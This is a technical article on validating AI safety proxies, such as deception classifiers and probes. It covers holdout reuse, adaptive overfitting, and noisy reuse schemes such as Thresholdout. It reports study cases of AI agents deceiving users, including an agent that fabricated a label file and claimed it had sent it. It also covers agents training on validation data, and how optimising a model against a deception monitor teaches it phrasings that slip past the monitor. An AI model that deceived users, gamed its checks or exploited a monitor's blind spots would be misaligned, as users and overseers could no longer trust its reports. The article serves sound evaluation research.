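# Holdout reuse, adaptive overfitting and preregistration in validating AI safety proxies

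## What a held-out test of a safety proxy can show

A safety proxy is a learned signal that stands in for a constraint nobody can check directly. For example, developers can't verify across millions of conversations that a language model never deceives its users. They instead train something easier to apply, such as a classifier that gives every conversation a suspicion score, and use the score to decide whether to block a reply, call in a person or delay a release. The true constraint is what they care about, in this case whether an answer was deceptive. To find out how well the proxy tracks it, they run the proxy on cases whose status someone has already established by other means, called the validation outcomes.

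The simplest safety proxy is a text classifier, which takes the words of a conversation as input. Often it is another language model with a prompt. *Caught in the Act* (2025) prompted GPT-4o to give each argument a deception score and an explanation.

An activation probe is a small classifier, sometimes a plain logistic regression, that takes the monitored model's internal activations as input. These are the long vectors of numbers that each layer produces for every word or word-piece as the model processes text. The model computes them anyway, so running a probe adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best of them performed about as well as a prompted Gemini model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

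A reward model learns from human choices between responses to score a response by how much people would like it. Developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes reward models as proxies for the true objective. They face more optimization pressure than most proxies because a whole training run is spent raising their scores.

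### Where the right answers come from

Researchers can get validation outcomes by asking people, but Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reported that human ratings are slow and expensive, and that they vary with the rater. People are also bad at spotting deception, so researchers create examples they know are deceptive. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) describes how an early team paid workers to write about hotel stays they had only imagined. Because the team had commissioned these texts, nobody had to judge whether they were deceptive.

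Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) applied the same method at scale in *Telling FIBS*, assembling 163,016 labelled transcripts. For most of them, they took an existing conversation, usually one whose answer they already knew to be truthful or deceptive, added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and supplied a yes or a no, so that the label followed from the construction. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but they relied on another language model to judge this, and they concede that the data are largely artificial.

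In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) staged the situation but did not script the agents' behaviour. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, added pressure such as a corrupted file or an order from a supposed superior, and had a language model compare each agent's report with the log of its actions. One agent had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

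Real incidents are the third source. They are more realistic than staged cases, but they come late and in small numbers, and they include only the deceptions that somebody caught.

All of this assumes that people agree on the right label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that people often can't agree on labels for strategic deception, because the label depends on what the model believes and wants. In one of their examples, the prompt casts Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret-service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini lies, and the benchmark that supplied the prompt would count this as dishonest, but the response reads like fiction and includes stage directions about the agent's ramrod posture. In another example, the prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and Gemini mostly kept to that when questioned.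 Smith and colleagues suspect that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief, in which case it wasn't lying.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of this problem by narrowing the true constraint to "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. Their training data are narrower still, because each false statement contradicts something established earlier in the same transcript. This makes the labels much more reliable, but it also excludes statements that are true but misleading, so a good score on such data is no evidence about them.

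### Splitting the data, and a worked example

A developer with labelled cases divides them into three sets. The training data set the proxy's internal weights. The development data serve for the choices around the training: which design to keep, which layer to probe, where to put the threshold. The holdout stays out of both and serves to judge the result. (Many machine-learning papers call the development data the "validation set", although its job is tuning.)

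Kramár and colleagues made sure that no prompt appeared in more than one of the three sets. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, picked the probe that did best on development data, and only then reported its error on the holdout. They found that the probe that did best on the holdout was often much better there than the one they had picked. If they had chosen by holdout error, they would have reported a lower error, but some of the improvement would have been luck.

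Suppose a developer has a deception classifier and a holdout of 400 labelled conversation transcripts, half of them deceptive. The classifier flags every transcript that scores above a fixed threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Honest | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of transcripts the proxy classifies correctly, here 360 of 400, or 90%. Sensitivity, or the true-positive rate, is the share of deceptive transcripts it flags, here 85%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest transcripts it flags, here 5%.

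Accuracy on the test depends on its half-and-half mix of deceptive and honest conversations, which real traffic won't have. If one conversation in a thousand is deceptive, then among 100,000 conversations the classifier flags 85 of the 100 deceptive ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones. About one flag in sixty is correct. The classifier's accuracy is then 95%, lower than the 99.9% it would get by never flagging anything.

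The fourth common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is calculated without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked deceptive transcript scores higher than a randomly picked honest one. The example contains 200 × 200 = 40,000 such pairs, so if the deceptive transcript scores higher in 38,000 of them, AUROC is 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5. Papers on probes tend to report AUROC first. Hollinsworth and colleagues report 98.7% for their best probes at detecting agents that pursue a hidden side task, against 97.7% for the best monitor that reads only the agent's actions.

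A detector with a high AUROC can still perform badly at the threshold used in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for false claims that had an AUROC of 0.979. When its threshold was set to flag 1% of innocent turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). At 2%, it caught 21. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found the same pattern in detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). They recommend reporting sensitivity at a stated low false-positive rate, separately for each kind of attack.

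### Why a holdout works

Write p for the classifier's true error rate over the whole population the transcripts came from, and p̂ for its error rate on the n transcripts in the holdout. If the developer fixes the classifier first and draws the transcripts afterwards, each transcript is like one toss of a biased coin, independent of the other tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, then says how unlikely a large gap is:

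P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of error one is prepared to run, and solve for the margin:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For n = 400 and δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.068, so if the observed accuracy is 90%, the true accuracy on the same half-and-half mix is between about 83% and 97% with 95% confidence. Sensitivity is measured on only 200 transcripts, so its margin is 9.6 points. For the 37 deceptive runs in *AgentDecept* the margin is 22 points, which is larger than the 18.9% itself. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases, and a margin of one point requires about 18,400.

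The formula doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how many parameters it has, so the method is widely useful, but its error bars are large. The usual textbook error bar, which assumes a bell curve, would be only 2.9 points here. However, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such bars are usually far too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred cases, whereas Hoeffding's bound holds for tests of any size.

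The classifier must also be independent of the cases that test it. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) fixes a particular classifier in its derivation before treating the errors on held-out cases as independent draws. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that the rule offers no automatic guarantee when the same sample is used both to fit and to evaluate the classifier. In the extreme case, a lookup table that stores the 400 test labels scores 100% on those cases but may do no better than chance on the next 400. Developers rarely do anything so crude, but they can lose independence in small steps. The remedies, from noisy feedback to preregistration, all try to preserve or restore it.

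The guarantee also covers only the population that the test cases came from. Tehabsim and colleagues set one jailbreak detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. The detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. Even a clean holdout from the curated collection would not have revealed this distribution shift.

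### Why safety holdouts are small

Collecting 18,400 cases per point of precision is hard for safety proxies because the failures are rare, at least in the models one would most like to monitor. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra deceived in 7 of 405 judged runs, even under deliberate pressure. At that rate, collecting 200 deceptive transcripts would take more than 11,000 runs. Claude Opus 5 produced none in 472 runs, so a developer who wanted deceptive examples from it would need another method, such as instructing it to lie. Critics could then object that a model following instructions isn't deceiving anyone. Each case also needs a label, and disputed cases need several people or a written rule. The resulting data is lopsided. For example, Kramár and colleagues list 33,132 short harmless prompts in their holdout and 320 attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

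When failures are rare, a test often finds none, and Hoeffding's bound is needlessly loose near zero. The rule of three gives a tighter bound. If n independent cases produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n. This is because the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true failure rate, and setting that to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug-safety staff apply the same rule to side effects that no trial patient suffered, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If the example classifier had flagged none of its 200 honest transcripts, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would still be about 1.5%, or 1,500 false alarms per 100,000 honest conversations.

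For Claude Opus 5 the rule gives an upper bound of 3/472, about 0.6%. But the 477 test tasks are variants of 257 originals, and if variants of the same original tend to have the same outcome, the effective number of cases is nearer 257 and the bound nearer 1.2%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) raises the same problem about the safety results that AI companies publish: repeated attempts at one task are not independent trials, and a reported 0% with no denominator may not be an exact zero. Sometimes a zero means that the test wasn't working. Anthropic once got a perfect score on a test of social bias and then discovered that the models weren't answering the questions.

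Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. To test whether harm occurs once in a hundred prompts, 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the risk of wrongly certifying a model below 5%. But 520 clean prompts provide almost no evidence about whether harm occurs once in a thousand prompts or once in two thousand, because they shift the odds by a factor of only 0.77. By the rule of three, bounding the rate at one in ten thousand requires 30,000 clean cases.

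### How the number loses its meaning

Such figures assume that the developer uses the holdout once, on a finished classifier. In practice a developer may score the classifier, adjust it, score it again and keep the version that did best. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as a closed feedback loop between the practitioner and the test set. Part of that version's score then comes from quirks of these 400 transcripts, and the gap between its score and its true performance is adaptive overfitting. If near-copies of the holdout transcripts are in the training data, a problem known as leakage, even the first score is too high. A developer who has avoided both problems can still see the results before deciding how to analyse them, which statisticians call forking paths. Suppose the developer reads through the 40 errors, decides that some transcripts were ambiguous, and drops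 twelve, ten of which the classifier had got wrong. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92.3% without any change to the classifier.

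## How repeated tuning turns a holdout into training data

A developer can bias a holdout's accuracy estimate without dropping any transcripts or changing the analysis. Suppose S is the holdout, acc_S(f) is the share of its transcripts that a classifier f gets right, and acc(f) is the share f would get right across the whole population. If the developer chose f without consulting S, the difference acc_S(f) − acc(f) is due to chance and averages out to zero. Adaptive overfitting is the upward bias in this difference that appears when the developer chose f based on earlier scores on S.

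Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, ask how large this difference can get over k queries. In each query, the developer submits a classifier and sees its accuracy. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write the t-th version as f_t = A(f₁, R₁, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1}), where R_i is the score of f_i and A is the method the developer uses to produce the next version from the earlier versions and their scores.

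*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false successes to selection, repeated testing and adaptive dependence. The paper is about AI agents that modify themselves and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score, but a person tuning a deception classifier faces the same three problems.

### Selection and repeated testing

A classifier that gives each transcript a fixed label chosen by coin flip has a true accuracy of 50%. Its score on the holdout of 400 transcripts is the average of 400 fair tosses, which varies around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points. The largest of 200 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 200 such classifiers scores about 50 + 2.75 × 2.5 ≈ 57% on the holdout.

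Each of those 200 scores was an unbiased estimate when the developer read it. The bias comes from picking the highest. It shrinks but doesn't disappear when the versions differ in quality, because the winner's rank then depends more on quality and less on chance.

Repeated testing makes a false success more likely over time. Suppose a developer tries one change a month, collects 400 new transcripts each time, and adopts the change if it passes a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If none of the changes has any effect, the chance of at least one false success within 14 months is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) cites a well-known web comic about the same problem, in which one colour of jelly bean appears to be linked to acne because so many colours were tested.

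As Sun and colleagues point out, both problems would arise even if every round used fresh data, and statisticians have a standard answer to them. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. Applied to Hoeffding's inequality, for k classifiers that the developer fixed in advance, it gives

P(any of the k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²)

and so a margin of ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n ). With k = 200, n = 400 and δ = 0.05, the margin grows from 6.8 points to 10.6. The lucky coin-flipper at 57% is well within 10.6 points of 50%, so a developer who applied the correction wouldn't be fooled. The 200 classifiers may resemble each other as closely as they like. The correction only requires that the developer chose all of them without looking at S.

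### The majority vote

The developer then swaps the "honest" and "deceptive" labels given by the coin-flippers that scored below half, and has all 200 vote on each transcript.

Reversing a classifier that scores 48% raises its score to 52%, so after reversal every classifier scores at least 50%. A draw from a bell curve is on average √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations from the mean, so the average score is now about 50 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 52%. On each transcript, about 104 of the 200 votes are therefore correct, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25) ≈ 7.1. The majority vote is wrong only if fewer than 100 are correct, which is 4/7.1 ≈ 0.56 standard deviations below the average. About 71% of a bell curve's area lies above that point, so the majority vote gets about 71% of the holdout right.

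On new transcripts a reversed coin flip is still a coin flip, and the vote's accuracy is 50%.

Blum and Hardt's version, the boosting attack, discards the low-scoring classifiers instead of reversing them, which would give about 65.5% with these numbers. In both versions, the developer only needs to know whether each classifier scored above or below 50%, so rounding the scores to the nearest percentage point would offer little protection.

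The vote's score of 71% is 21 points above its true accuracy, which is outside the corrected margin of 10.6 points. Counting the vote as a 201st test widens that margin by less than a hundredth of a point. An ordinary significance test would put the probability of scoring 71% by chance at less than one in a trillion, even after multiplying by 201 to correct for the number of tests.

Hoeffding's inequality requires the vote to be independent of the labels in S, but the vote is computed from the 200 scores, which depend on those labels. The transcripts in S are therefore no longer a fair sample of the vote's mistakes. A Bonferroni correction doesn't fix this, because it adds up the error risks of tests that are each valid on their own, and this test isn't.

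An honest count would have to include every vote the developer might have ended up with. The developer could have kept or reversed each of the 200 classifiers, which makes 2²⁰⁰ possible votes, and putting k = 2²⁰⁰ into the formula gives a margin of 42 points. That does cover the 71%, but nobody can use a test with a margin of 42 points. (The Ladder and Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, both ration feedback so that the number of possible outcomes stays small.)

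### How fast the error grows

The error grows like √(log k / n) when the k versions are fixed in advance. It can grow like √(k / n) when the holdout is reused adaptively with plain scores, which Feldman and colleagues describe as an exponential loss in k. The reverse-and-vote recipe's excess over 50% is roughly √(k/n)/π when k is well below n. The table gives both cases for a holdout of 400.

| Coin-flip classifiers | 95% margin if fixed in advance | Score of the best one | Score of the vote |
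|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7 points | 54% | 55% |
| 50 | 9.7 points | 56% | 61% |
| 200 | 10.6 points | 57% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 11.5 points | 58% | 90% |

With ten queries, the vote is only slightly worse than picking the best scorer, and the corrected margin still covers it. A vote among random guesses reaches 90% after a thousand queries, the same score as the deception classifier in the earlier worked example.

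Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) stress in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the two rates also imply very different data requirements. The necessary sample grows with the logarithm of the number of queries when they are fixed in advance, but in proportion to that number when they are chosen adaptively. To keep the error below 5 points, a developer needs about 1,800 transcripts for 200 versions fixed in advance and about 2,100 for 1,000. Against the vote, the developer needs about 8,100 for 200 versions and about 40,500 for 1,000. Deceptive transcripts are so costly to collect that 40,500 labelled cases is unrealistic.

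A developer can overfit the holdout without many rounds of feedback. The developer could have written down all 200 coin-flippers before seeing any scores, because only the final vote depends on the scores.

### Would anyone do this by accident?

An ordinary way to build a classifier is to keep the versions that beat the baseline and average them. If the developer makes that comparison on the holdout, this is the boosting attack, even though the versions are not coin flips.

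Dwork and colleagues give an example that looks even more innocent, in which an analyst combines d measurements on each of n cases into one score. The analyst gives each measurement the sign of its average in the sample, then adds them up. If the measurements are pure noise, the score should average zero, but on the sample it averages √(2d/(πn)) standard deviations. With 200 measurements and 400 cases that's 0.56, the same as in the vote, because the arithmetic is the same. A developer who picks the sign of 200 activation features by their correlation with the holdout labels would be doing much the same thing.

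Real developers also start with classifiers that do better than guessing. Feldman and colleagues suggest that n should then count only the cases that are hard to classify. Suppose the deception classifier reliably gets 320 of the 400 transcripts right and guesses on the other 80, which are all close to its threshold. On average it gets 360 right, or 90%. The developer tries 200 variants that differ only in their guesses on those 80, then reverses and votes as before. With 200 queries against 80 cases, the vote gets about 90% of the doubtful ones right, which raises the holdout score to 98% while true accuracy stays at 90%. The overfitting adds only 8 points to the score, but it hides four-fifths of the errors the developer needed to see.

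Freedman's paradox is the version of this problem that statisticians have known longest. In 1983 David Freedman simulated an outcome and a set of explanatory variables unrelated to it. He kept the variables that looked significant, reran the regression on those alone, and found "significant" relationships. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to show what goes wrong when variables are selected and tested on the same data.

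The paradox is easy to reproduce with the coin-flippers. At the 5% level, about ten of the 200 will score significantly above or below 50%. If the developer discards the other 190 and tests the ten again on the same 400 transcripts, all ten pass because the data haven't changed. A standard test of the ten together gives a chance of less than one in a million that noise would produce such results. After reversing those that scored below 50%, a majority vote of the ten is about 64% accurate on these transcripts. On 400 new transcripts, the expected number of the ten that pass is only 0.5. The second test was misleading because it didn't account for the developer having selected the ten from 200 using the same data.

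An AI agent can keep querying a holdout long after a person would lose patience. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a system that builds specialised models automatically, using one evaluation set to diagnose errors, choose between versions and decide when to stop. The paper warns of adaptive overfitting and recommends a separate test set for the final report. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) notes that in such a loop the hypotheses, code and data can all change in response to the same validation signal.

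The evidence on how much harm this does is mixed. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and under some existing schemes as many as 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. But Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude-based agents tune models for up to several hundred rounds on eight tasks, including reward modelling, and found no overfitting when the agents saw only scores. These results are compatible, since a run can accept many useless changes that each inflate the score only slightly. Bertran and colleagues also used validation sets of at least 5,000 cases. With 300 queries and 5,000 cases, even the coin-flip vote would gain only about 8 points, compared with more than 25 with 400 cases. The √(k/n) rate is best read as the damage a developer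 could do. Much-reused public benchmarks have mostly shown far less, but it would be unwise to rely on that with a holdout of 400 cases.

### Neighbouring problems

Ordinary overfitting happens when a classifier fits the quirks of its training data. A holdout reveals this because the classifier scores lower on it than on the training data. In adaptive overfitting, the holdout score is also too high, so the developer sees no gap. This can happen even if the training code never touched a holdout transcript, because information about the holdout reached the classifier through the developer's choices.

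When Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means, the agents often trained on the examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents never saw. This is ordinary overfitting, with the holdout used as the training set. The coin-flip vote produces a similar result using only scores.

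Distribution shift can cause the same drop in score as adaptive overfitting. Suppose a classifier scores 90% on the old holdout and 82% on a newly collected one. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) splits such a drop into three parts: an adaptivity gap between the old score and true performance on the old population, a distribution gap between the old population and the new one, and sampling error in the new test. A single classifier's scores aren't enough to separate the first two. Comparing many classifiers can help, because adaptive overfitting should make later, more heavily tuned versions drop further. On the image benchmarks that Recht and colleagues re-created, later models dropped less, so they attributed most of the drop to the distribution gap.

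Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. People sometimes apply it to all of the problems above. Hardt (2025) cites it among critics' reasons to distrust benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. For safety proxies, the term is more useful if it is limited to cases in which the developer measured the proxy properly and then made it unreliable by optimising a model against it.

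Suppose a developer locks the deception classifier, tests it once, and correctly finds that it catches 85% of deceptive replies. One deceptive reply in a thousand uses a phrasing the classifier always misses. The holdout's 200 deceptive transcripts probably contain no example of it, and a phrasing this rare hardly affects the 85% rate. The developer then trains the language model to get low suspicion scores from the classifier. Training reinforces replies that score low, so the rare phrasing spreads until most deceptive replies use it and the classifier catches almost none of them.

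The original measurement was valid. If the developer collected another 400 transcripts from the model as it was before training, the classifier would do about as well on them as it did the first time. That check would expose adaptive overfitting, but to detect a Goodhart effect the developer has to sample from the model after training. This is why a reward model can pass a sound validation and still fail during the training run it was built for. Both problems can occur together if the developer trains the model against the classifier, patches the classifier, and scores the patched version on the old holdout.

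### Hard cases

Showing a developer only the scores, and never the data, does not protect the holdout. The vote still works if somebody else runs the classifiers and reports the scores. If the developer can also choose the verdict on each transcript, exact scores reveal even more. Changing one verdict moves the accuracy up or down by 0.25 points, which reveals that transcript's label, and 401 such queries recover the whole set. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used a similar method in the first stage of a cancer-screening contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. He worked out the hidden labels from the reported scores, a small batch at a time, and reached fourth place out of 848 without training a classifier for the task.

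A team can overfit a holdout even if each member looks at it only once. If 200 colleagues each test one version and post the score in a shared channel, the next person to build a classifier is in the same position as a single developer who has made 200 queries, because the scores can influence later choices no matter who made the queries. If the colleagues work in isolation and a manager picks the best of their 200 versions at the end, there is selection but no adaptive dependence, and the 10.6-point margin is valid. Blum and Hardt note a similar risk in competitions, where keeping a separate record of feedback for each team is safe only if nobody enters under several accounts.

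Re-tuning a threshold after a failed validation is less clear-cut. Say the developer needs 90% sensitivity, gets 85%, lowers the threshold until the classifier flags 180 of the 200 deceptive transcripts, and reports 90%. That figure is still a reasonable estimate if the scores themselves haven't changed, because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same 9.6-point margin for every possible threshold at once as for a single one. But the second validation is worthless as a test, because any classifier can reach 90% sensitivity if the developer lowers the threshold far enough. There is about an even chance that the true sensitivity is below 90%. Lowering the threshold also raises the false-positive rate, which the developer should report at the new threshold.

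The problem gets worse if the developer also reads the 30 missed transcripts and adds a feature to catch them. The inequality then no longer applies, because the scores have changed in response to the holdout. Dwork and colleagues list "analyst-in-the-loop decisions" of this kind among the everyday ways people reuse a holdout.

Finally, a developer may read in a published paper that probes on a certain layer did best on a public benchmark, build one on that layer, and test it once on the same benchmark. The developer has made only one query, but the choice of layer came from other people's queries to the same cases. The harm depends on how much information about those cases went into that choice. If the paper compared 60 layers, with every probe fixed in advance, and the developer copies the winning probe, the bound for 60 versions applies and the margin on 400 cases rises from 6.8 points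 to 9.9. If the layer was chosen through years of published and unpublished tuning on that benchmark, nobody knows k, the number of versions tried. If the layer was instead chosen using different transcripts, drawn independently, the margin stays at 6.8 points.

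## Adding noise to holdout answers: differential privacy and the reusable holdout

In all of these cases, the developer learned something about 400 particular transcripts that isn't true of the wider population. Whoever runs the holdout can limit this by adding random noise to every score before reporting it. The developer still learns roughly how good a classifier is, but can't tell whether it got a few more or fewer transcripts right by luck.

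In the coin-flip vote, if normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points is added to each of the 200 scores, the developer often reverses the wrong classifiers, and the vote's holdout score drops from 71% to about 55%. The noise also makes each score much less accurate, so a classifier that really scores 90% may be reported as scoring 80% or 100%. To work out how much noise is enough, and for how many queries, computer scientists borrowed a definition from research on privacy.

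### Differential privacy

Privacy researchers wanted to publish statistics about a group of people without exposing any one member. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, apply their definition to holdouts. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output, such as a score. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in a single case, and for any set O of possible outputs,

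Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ

Swapping one transcript for any other can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the swap makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely. When δ is zero, the property is called pure differential privacy.

An exact score fails this test for every ε. If the swap changes the number of correct verdicts from 360 to 359, a report of "90%" goes from certain to impossible. The usual fix is to add Laplace noise, whose probability density falls by a factor of e with every additional distance b from zero; b is called the scale. Swapping one transcript can change holdout accuracy by at most 0.25 points, so noise with a scale of b points gives ε = 0.25/b. A scale of 2.5 points gives ε = 0.1. Swapping one deceptive transcript for another can change the true-positive rate or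 AUROC by 0.5 points, so those measures need twice as much noise for the same ε.

### Why it protects the holdout

If the developer accesses the holdout only through a differentially private procedure, anything they then do with the answers, including building the next classifier, is also differentially private with respect to the holdout. This is the post-processing property, and it means the privacy guarantee holds however the developer makes decisions.

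If the developer replaced one holdout transcript, say number 17, with a fresh one from the same population and reran the whole development, any particular classifier would be at most e^ε times likelier to emerge from the original run than from the rerun. In the rerun, the developer would build the classifier without number 17, so that transcript would be a fair test, and the chance of a correct verdict on it would equal the classifier's true accuracy. In the original run, that chance can therefore be at most e^ε times as high.

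The same goes for the other 399 transcripts, so on average the holdout score is at most e^ε times the true accuracy. If ε is 0.1 for the whole exchange, a developer who can do no better than chance will score at most 55.3% on average, however they combine the answers.

A developer with only one holdout needs a bound on the probability of a bad result, not just on the average. Dwork and colleagues start from a classifier fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, at most about one holdout in 3,000 would overstate its accuracy by 10 points or more. Any two holdouts differ in at most 400 transcripts, so if the exchange is 0.01-differentially private, changing from one holdout to any other multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(0.01 × 400), or about 55. The chance that the developer ends up with a classifier whose accuracy the holdout overstates by 10 points or more is then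 at most about 55 in 3,000, or 1.8%. Dwork and colleagues call the logarithm of the multiplying factor the max-information between the holdout and the output.

### The transfer theorem

A more careful version of the argument tolerates a much larger ε. If M is ε-differentially private and produces a classifier f from a holdout of n independent cases, then

P(|acc_S(f) − acc(f)| > ε) ≤ 6 exp(−ε²n)

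This is called a transfer theorem because it derives an accuracy guarantee from a privacy guarantee. It assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population and that the measure is an average of values between 0 and 1, or another statistic that no single case can change much. Every contact with the holdout must also go through M, so a developer who reads the misclassified transcripts loses the guarantee. The bound covers one classifier at a time, so a bound on k answers together still requires the Bonferroni correction.

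With 400 transcripts, the right-hand side falls to 5% at ε = 0.109. This gives a margin of 10.9 points, compared with 6.8 for a single test of a locked classifier. The 10.9 points don't include the noise added to the answers.

The protection holds under adaptive queries because differential privacy composes. The probability of a whole sequence of answers is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Given the same earlier answers, the developer is equally likely to ask any particular next question whether the holdout is S or S′. Replacing S with S′ therefore changes each probability in the product by a factor of at most e^ε, so k answers together are kε-differentially private. Dwork and colleagues point out that earlier notions of stability lacked this property, so several stable algorithms run in sequence could be unstable as a whole.

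Adding up the epsilons overstates the likely privacy loss, because some answers make S look more likely, others make S′ look more likely, and these partly cancel. If we allow δ to be slightly above zero, the total grows only like ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) when ε is small. Composition also explains why the developer can't get around the noise by submitting the same classifier 100 times and averaging the answers. Averaging shrinks the noise, but every repeat adds to the total privacy loss.

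### Thresholdout

The plain method adds noise to every answer, and the total ε rises with every query. Thresholdout, the algorithm behind the reusable holdout, charges only for some of them. The developer has full use of the training data, and Thresholdout uses the holdout to check whether a classifier's training score can be trusted. It needs a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B. Dwork and colleagues specify these steps:

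1. Set the working threshold to T plus Laplace noise of scale 2σ.
2. When a query arrives, refuse it if the budget has run out.
3. Otherwise, compute the gap between the training value and the holdout value, and draw new noise of scale 4σ.
4. If the gap is no larger than the working threshold plus that noise, return the training value exactly. The budget stays as it was.
5. If the gap is larger, return the holdout value plus noise of scale σ, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for the working threshold.

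Suppose the developer of the deception classifier has 2,000 training transcripts, T is 4 points, σ is 1 point and B is 2. The noise values in this example are invented, but typical of those scales.

| Version | Training score | Holdout score | Gap | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 91.5% | 90.0% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 91.5% | 2 |
| 200 activation features added | 97.0% | 89.0% | 8.0 | 6.8 | 88.3% | 1 |
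| Cut back to 20 features | 92.5% | 91.25% | 1.25 | 4.5 | 92.5% | 1 |
| Different layer | 92.0% | 90.5% | 1.5 | 0.8 | 91.7% | 0 |
| Any further version | | | | | Refused | 0 |

The first and third answers only confirm numbers the developer already had. The second shows that a classifier had overfitted its training data and gives a usable estimate of its real accuracy. The fourth is a false alarm that used up the budget. The gap was only 1.5 points, but an unlucky draw lowered the threshold to 0.8. With these settings, a 1.5-point gap causes a false alarm nearly a third of the time.

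A developer whose classifiers rarely overfit can keep querying the holdout for a very long time. In theory, Thresholdout can answer a number of queries exponential in n, as long as at most about n² of them are overfitted. This is possible because a long run of "no problem" answers reveals very little about the holdout.

### The experiment

To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues simulated a developer who picks promising variables and combines them. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 variables drawn from a normal distribution. They assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

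The simulated developer kept a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and holdout data and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The developer then chose up to 500 of the remaining variables, taking those most strongly correlated with the label in the training data, and let each vote according to the sign of its correlation. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier built from 500 variables scored over 63% on both the training data and the holdout, but no better than chance on fresh data. The result held over 100 repetitions, with a standard deviation below half a percentage point. Cross-validation and the bootstrap, two standard ways of reusing data, wouldn't have helped, because the developer would still have used the same cases to choose the variables and to test the result.

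Dwork and colleagues then repeated the procedure with Thresholdout, using a threshold of 4 points and a noise setting of 1 point. The developer's classifier no longer overfitted the holdout. The reported accuracy could still be up to 4 points off, since Thresholdout returns the training score whenever the gap between the training and holdout scores is below the threshold.

A method that blocked every discovery would also pass this test, so they repeated it with some real signal. They shifted 20 of the 10,000 variables by 0.06 standard deviations, up or down depending on the label. The developer still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, and its reported score was valid. The best possible classifier for these data adds up the 20 real variables and is right about 60.6% of the time. In the first experiment, a developer with an ordinary holdout got a higher score than that from pure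 noise.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it comes from one synthetic task with a holdout 25 times as large as the one in the example. Dwork and colleagues also used less noise than their proof requires, and drew it from a normal distribution instead of a Laplace distribution. They say the values in the proof "are not intended for direct application".

### How many queries are possible

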